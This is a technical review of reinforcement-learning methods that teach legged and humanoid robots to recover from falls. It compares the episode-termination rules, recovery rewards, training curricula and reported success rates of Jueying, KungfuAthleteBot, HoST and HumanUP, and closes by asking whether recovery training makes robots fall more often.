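Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion*, taught a 40 kg four-legged robot called Jueying to trot, steer and recover from falls. They first trained a trotting policy and a recovery policy separately. A trotting episode ended when any part of the robot except its feet touched the ground, when the body tilted more than 90 degrees, or at the time limit. A recovery episode ended only at the time limit, because a robot that is getting up has to pass through states that would end a trotting episode.

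Each recovery episode began with the robot in one of nine poses: standing normally, standing with straight knees, sprawling, crouching, kneeling, or lying on its back, belly, left side or right side. The reward covered the orientation, height and velocity of the base, the effort and speed of the joints, and ground contact by the body and feet, but it didn't prescribe a sequence of movements. The trained robot used gravity to roll over where it could and otherwise pushed itself over with an elbow. Once it was up, it stepped to steady itself.

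Yang and colleagues then combined the two policies. They copied each one four times to make eight "expert" networks and added a gating network, which assigns each expert a weight α between 0 and 1 according to the robot's current state. The weights add up to 1. At every control step, 25 times a second, the code averages the experts' internal parameters to build a new network:

W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + α₈W₈

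This temporary network chooses the next joint targets. All eight experts and the gating network then trained together to follow a moving target, with starting poses from both trotting and recovery. Yang and colleagues list termination rules for the separate tasks but not for this combined stage. Under the trotting rule, any episode that began with the robot on its back would have ended at the first step, so they presumably switched that rule off.

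The experts specialised during this stage. For example, one became most active when the robot lay on its back, and two others took over left and right turns, which neither original policy had learned. Yang and colleagues also tried a mixture of experts, a more common design that averages the experts' outputs instead of their parameters. It did about as well at recovery and forward trotting but steered unevenly and couldn't keep the robot facing a moving target.

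On the real robot, the combined policy recovered from several fallen poses. During one indoor run, the robot tripped three times in a row and took about 0.5 seconds to right its body and another 0.4 seconds to resume trotting. On a grass slope, it got up from a fallen pose, and when someone later knocked it down, it got up again and carried on. The manufacturer's fixed recovery routine took more than 12 seconds to stand the robot up, though standing up is a longer task than recovering from a trip. Yang and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations and don't give a success rate.

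### Three seconds to get up

*KungfuAthleteBot* trains a single network, without separate experts, to track motions and recover from falls. The network controls a simulated Unitree G1 as it copies martial arts movements reconstructed from 197 videos of professional athletes. The videos don't show what to do after a fall, so the network had to learn recovery from the training set-up.

Some episodes start from a moment in the reference motion and others from a fallen pose. To collect fallen poses, the researchers switched off the simulated motors and let the robot collapse under gravity, with varying contact friction. The robot landed face up, face down or on its side, sometimes with twisted limbs. For starts on the reference motion, the code is more likely to select slow moments, because reconstructed jumps are often physically impossible and a robot that starts in the middle of one may be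 unable to continue.

When the robot's shoulders are too far above or below their height in the reference, the code adds three recovery penalties to the ordinary tracking reward. The first grows with the square of the height error at each shoulder, and the second grows with the square of the error in body orientation. The third discourages the robot from sliding along the ground before it stands.

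A squared penalty is useful after a fall because it is steepest when the error is large. Suppose both shoulders are 0.9 m too low. With the published weight of 2, the height penalty is 2 × 2 × 0.9² = 3.24 per step. Raising the shoulders by 10 cm cuts it to 2.56, so even a small push off the floor increases the reward. DeepMimic's exponential term for the hands and feet would be nearly zero at both heights.

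The code checks tracking limits on body height, orientation, ankles, wrists and joint angles. Breaking any one of them ends the episode at once, unless the shoulders are at the wrong height. In that case there is a grace period, and the episode ends only after 150 consecutive steps with at least one limit broken, which is three seconds at 50 steps a second. The count returns to zero if the robot gets back within every limit, even for one step.

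As printed, the rule can end an episode while the robot is still getting up. The grace period stops applying once the shoulders reach the right height, even if one elbow is still 40 degrees from the reference. The joint limit, which is 30 degrees in the last stage of training, then ends the episode. The robot therefore has to be close to the reference pose, as well as upright, when the grace period ends. A falling robot can also exceed a tilt or joint limit before its shoulders have dropped far enough to start the grace period. Episodes that begin on the ground avoid this second problem because the shoulders are low from the first step.

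The tracking limits also change during training, which has three stages. They tighten in the second stage and partly relax in the third, when the researchers add stronger disturbances. For the body's height, the limit goes from 0.5 m to 0.3 m and back to 0.5 m. On a 360-degree side flip, a policy trained under the second stage's limits from the start stopped improving at an average reward of 7.8, compared with 54.6 for the three-stage policy. If those figures are totals per episode, part of the gap comes from the strict policy's shorter episodes.

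### Recovery time and tracking accuracy

The *KungfuAthleteBot* policy took 0.69 seconds on average to get from a fallen pose to a stable stand. Other methods, started from the same poses, averaged between 1.6 and 6.7 seconds. These averages include only trials in which the robot stood up, and the paper reports no success rates for the comparison, so a method that often failed could still have a low average time. The real G1 recovered from all four groups of fallen poses and resumed its motion, but the paper does not report a success rate for those trials either.

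Recovery speed also depends on the designers' goals, and the slowest method in the comparison deliberately trains the robot to rise slowly. *KungfuAthleteBot* acknowledges that faster recovery can increase motor wear, mechanical stress and danger to people nearby. But it notes that time on the ground matters in robot boxing and football, because a fallen robot can't defend itself or play.

*KungfuAthleteBot* tested tracking on seven difficult clips, including a backflip and a spinning jump, with six simulated runs of each. Its policy completed all 42 runs, with average joint errors of about 1 to 2 degrees. Of three general-purpose tracking systems, two never completed a run, and the third completed 14 of 18 runs on three of the clips and none on the other four. Those systems are designed to follow arbitrary motions, while *KungfuAthleteBot* trained its policy on this collection, so the comparison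 doesn't show that learning to recover improved tracking.

The experiments that removed parts of the method are more informative. They all use a five-minute Tai Chi sequence, with training episodes of up to 500 steps, or ten seconds:

| Training set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Fallen starts, no grace period | Every episode lasts one step |
| Fallen starts, three-second grace period | Episodes last about 150 steps, and the robot neither stands up nor tracks the motion |
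| Full method without the height penalty | Episodes last 300–400 steps, with partial tracking but no recovery |
| Full method without the orientation penalty | Training collapses after about 5,000 updates |
| Full method | Episodes last 500 steps, and the robot recovers and tracks |

In the second row, the average of 150 steps equals the length of the grace period, so the robots were probably staying down until the code reset them. The grace period gave them time to practise getting up, but they didn't learn to do it until training also included starts on the reference motion.

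The first two rows leave out the ordinary episodes that start on the reference, so they don't show how the full method would perform without a grace period. It could presumably still learn to track, because those episodes would continue as usual. The researchers also tested only one grace period, three seconds. That is more than four times as long as the trained policy needs, but a policy early in training needs more time, and a one-second limit might have ended its first slow attempts.

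### Policies that only get up

A separate get-up policy avoids the conflict between walking and getting up, because it can train without a fall rule while the walking policy keeps its strict one. In 2025, two groups trained such get-up policies for the G1 without recorded human motion to copy.

*Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called HoST. Each training episode lasts 500 steps, and the paper describes no failure condition that would end it sooner. The robot starts on flat ground, leaning on a platform or wall, or lying on a gentle slope.

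One of the main rewards depends on head height. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the head is at least 1 m above the floor and decreases smoothly below that. With the published settings, it is about 0.15 at 10 cm, 0.56 at 50 cm and 0.91 at 80 cm, so the robot gets more reward at every stage of rising. Other rewards apply only above certain heights. For example, those for standing still and upright start once the base is above 0.65 m.

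Huang and colleagues found that the hardest part was getting from a fallen position to a stable kneel, so they supplemented these rewards with an upward force on the robot's base, which acts only when the trunk is nearly vertical. The force starts at 200 newtons, about 58% of the robot's weight, and drops by 20 newtons each time the robot meets a target for head height at the end of an episode, until it reaches zero. Without this help, the robot learned to stand only from the platform, which already supports its trunk.

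The same target controls how far each commanded joint angle can be from the current angle. This limit starts at 1 radian and gradually shrinks to 0.25. With a knee stiffness of 200 Nm/rad, the maximum spring torque falls from 200 to 50 Nm. Policies trained without the shrinking limit also learned to stand but moved violently. On flat ground, they scored more than three times as high on the paper's measure of jerky joint movement.

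A robot learning to get up also has to balance many rewards. Huang and colleagues divide the rewards into four groups and train a separate critic for each. When they used a single critic with the same rewards, the success rate was 0% on all four surfaces.

He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, present HumanUP, a method that trains in two stages. The first stage lets a policy find any way of getting up, with almost no penalty for violent movement. This policy gets up in under a second, which is too fast for a real robot, so they stretch the movement to eight seconds and train a second policy to copy it smoothly from many starting poses and on varied terrain. Training with all the rewards and restrictions at once failed completely.

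To get realistic starting poses, He and colleagues dropped the simulated robot from half a metre and let it settle for ten seconds. They collected 20,000 poses with the robot on its back and 20,000 with it on its front, and used half of each set for training. When they trained on a single pose instead, the success rate on poses the policy hadn't seen decreased from 95% to 65% when starting on the back, and from 92% to 30% when starting on the front, which requires rolling over first.

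The results for recovery look like this, with the grace period from *KungfuAthleteBot* for comparison:

| Work | What ends a recovery episode | Success in simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Time limit | No rate given | Several recoveries, no rate given |
| Huang and colleagues | 500-step limit | 94.2–99.8% | 20 of 20 |
| He and colleagues | No failure condition in the main text | 95.3% from the back, 92.1% from the front | 78.3% from the back |
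| *KungfuAthleteBot* | 150 steps in a row outside the limits, or at once if the shoulders are at the right height | No rate given | All four groups of poses, no rate given |

These rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the success criteria and hardware tests differ. Huang and colleagues count a simulated trial as successful if the base rises above 0.6 or 0.7 m and stays there, while He and colleagues require the head to be at least 1.1 m high at the end. The 78.3% from He and colleagues was measured on six surfaces, including wet grass, a slope and snow, where the manufacturer's controller succeeded 41.7% of the time. Huang and colleagues ran their 20 trials in the laboratory. They also tested outdoors, and report some failures when the robot stood up from a seat and hit its surroundings, which it can't see.

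A controller can also succeed in simulation with movements that are unsuitable for a real robot. He et al. tested an earlier method designed for animated characters, and it got up from the back in 93% of trials. But its commands were about ten times as jerky as those of their own method, and the character kept jumping after it had stood up. They raise the same concern about physics-based imitation in general, including PHC, a 2023 controller that lets simulated characters get up after a failure and rejoin the motion. These characters have more joints than a real humanoid, and their physics is simplified, so their policies can move body parts faster than a robot's motors could.

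Details of the simulated body matter more on the ground than in walking. After He and colleagues trained a policy with a simplified collision shape, it succeeded in 94% of simulated trials with the full shape but failed all five attempts on a real, flat floor. They attribute the failures to the robot making contact at different points than in training.

### Learning how to land

A get-up policy starts once the robot is on the ground, when the impact may already have damaged it. Training a robot to land well requires episodes that continue through the impact, so that the reward can favour a soft landing.

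Shi and colleagues' self-protective policy learned to brace its arm in a triangle, which spreads the impact over several joints and rigid parts. It also spread its legs to lower the body, and kept its head, torso and pelvis from hitting the ground hard. A person can sacrifice an arm to protect the head because the arm heals, but a robot's rigid parts don't absorb much of the impact and can't repair themselves, so these motions aren't simply copies of human reflexes.

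Meng and colleagues keep their protective policy inactive until their fall predictor triggers it. They tested it on a real G1 in a forward fall off a step, in backward and sideways falls, and in a trip over a rope while running at 3 m/s. Because the protective policy is separate, the walking policy can train as before, and a gentler landing doesn't change how much reward the walking policy loses in a fall.

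Learning to fall can be difficult even with time to practise. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable solution, partly because contact forces change abruptly. When given a motion to imitate, the robot learned to turn so that its padded areas hit the ground first. It had no structural damage after repeated trials, but the padding also protected it, so the trials don't show how much the learned movement contributed.

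A robot with separate policies for walking, landing and getting up must switch between them. It may stand up in a pose that its walking policy has never encountered, or stand up without returning to its task. Huang and colleagues leave the connection to a walking controller for future work. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, argues that recovery should include resuming the task. *KungfuAthleteBot* does this by returning to the reference motion.

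### More training and new dead ends

The clearest measured drawback is that *KungfuAthleteBot* needed roughly six times as many training updates to learn recovery alongside tracking, for about the same accuracy. The researchers measured this only on the slow Tai Chi sequence, and the increase could be different for a backflip.

Adding only the recovery penalties, without starting any episodes on the ground, left episode length and tracking error almost unchanged. The extra training therefore seems to come from practising recovery, not from the penalties.

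Continuing after a fall also brings back the kind of local optimum in which DeepMimic's characters mimed their flips on the floor. In newer experiments, the G1 that stayed down for 150 steps and the one that couldn't reach a kneel without an upward force both had time to get up, but neither found a way. These results show that policies can get stuck without the right starting states, rewards or physical help, but not how often an ordinary walking policy would get stuck if a programmer switched off its fall rule.

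Different kinds of recovery can interfere with each other, too. Huang et al. could train policies to rise from the back or from the front, but performance dropped when they trained one policy on both. Getting up from the front also required stricter limits on the hips to prevent violent movement. He et al. avoided the problem by using one policy to roll the robot onto its back and another to get it up. *KungfuAthleteBot* handles both positions with a single policy, so the conflict is avoidable, but the methods differ in too many ways to show what resolved it.

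### Whether robots that can get up fall more often

A robot that can get up loses less reward when it falls, so the break-even calculation for a fast gait implies that it should accept more falls. Designers can offset this by penalizing time on the ground. In *KungfuAthleteBot*, a robot lying with its shoulders 0.9 m too low and its body orientation 90 degrees off would receive recovery penalties of about 5.7 per step, if the code measures orientation error in radians. Perfect tracking earns at most 7.9. The robot therefore still has a strong incentive to stay up, though the penalties stop once it is standing again.

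None of these studies measured whether recovery training makes a robot fall more often. The tracking comparison in *KungfuAthleteBot* comes closest, but its two measures could miss occasional falls. A robot that falls and gets up within the grace period can still complete all 500 steps, so the fall doesn't reduce the episode length. Frequent falls would noticeably raise the average tracking error, but one 0.7-second fall per minute affects only about 1% of the steps.

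Yang and colleagues' real robot tripped three times in a row, but they don't attribute any of this to recovery training. They note that its motors reached their torque limits more often on that floor, and they didn't test a trot-only policy on the same course. A direct test would be to train two policies with the same walking reward, one with recovery training and one without, and count their falls under identical pushes.
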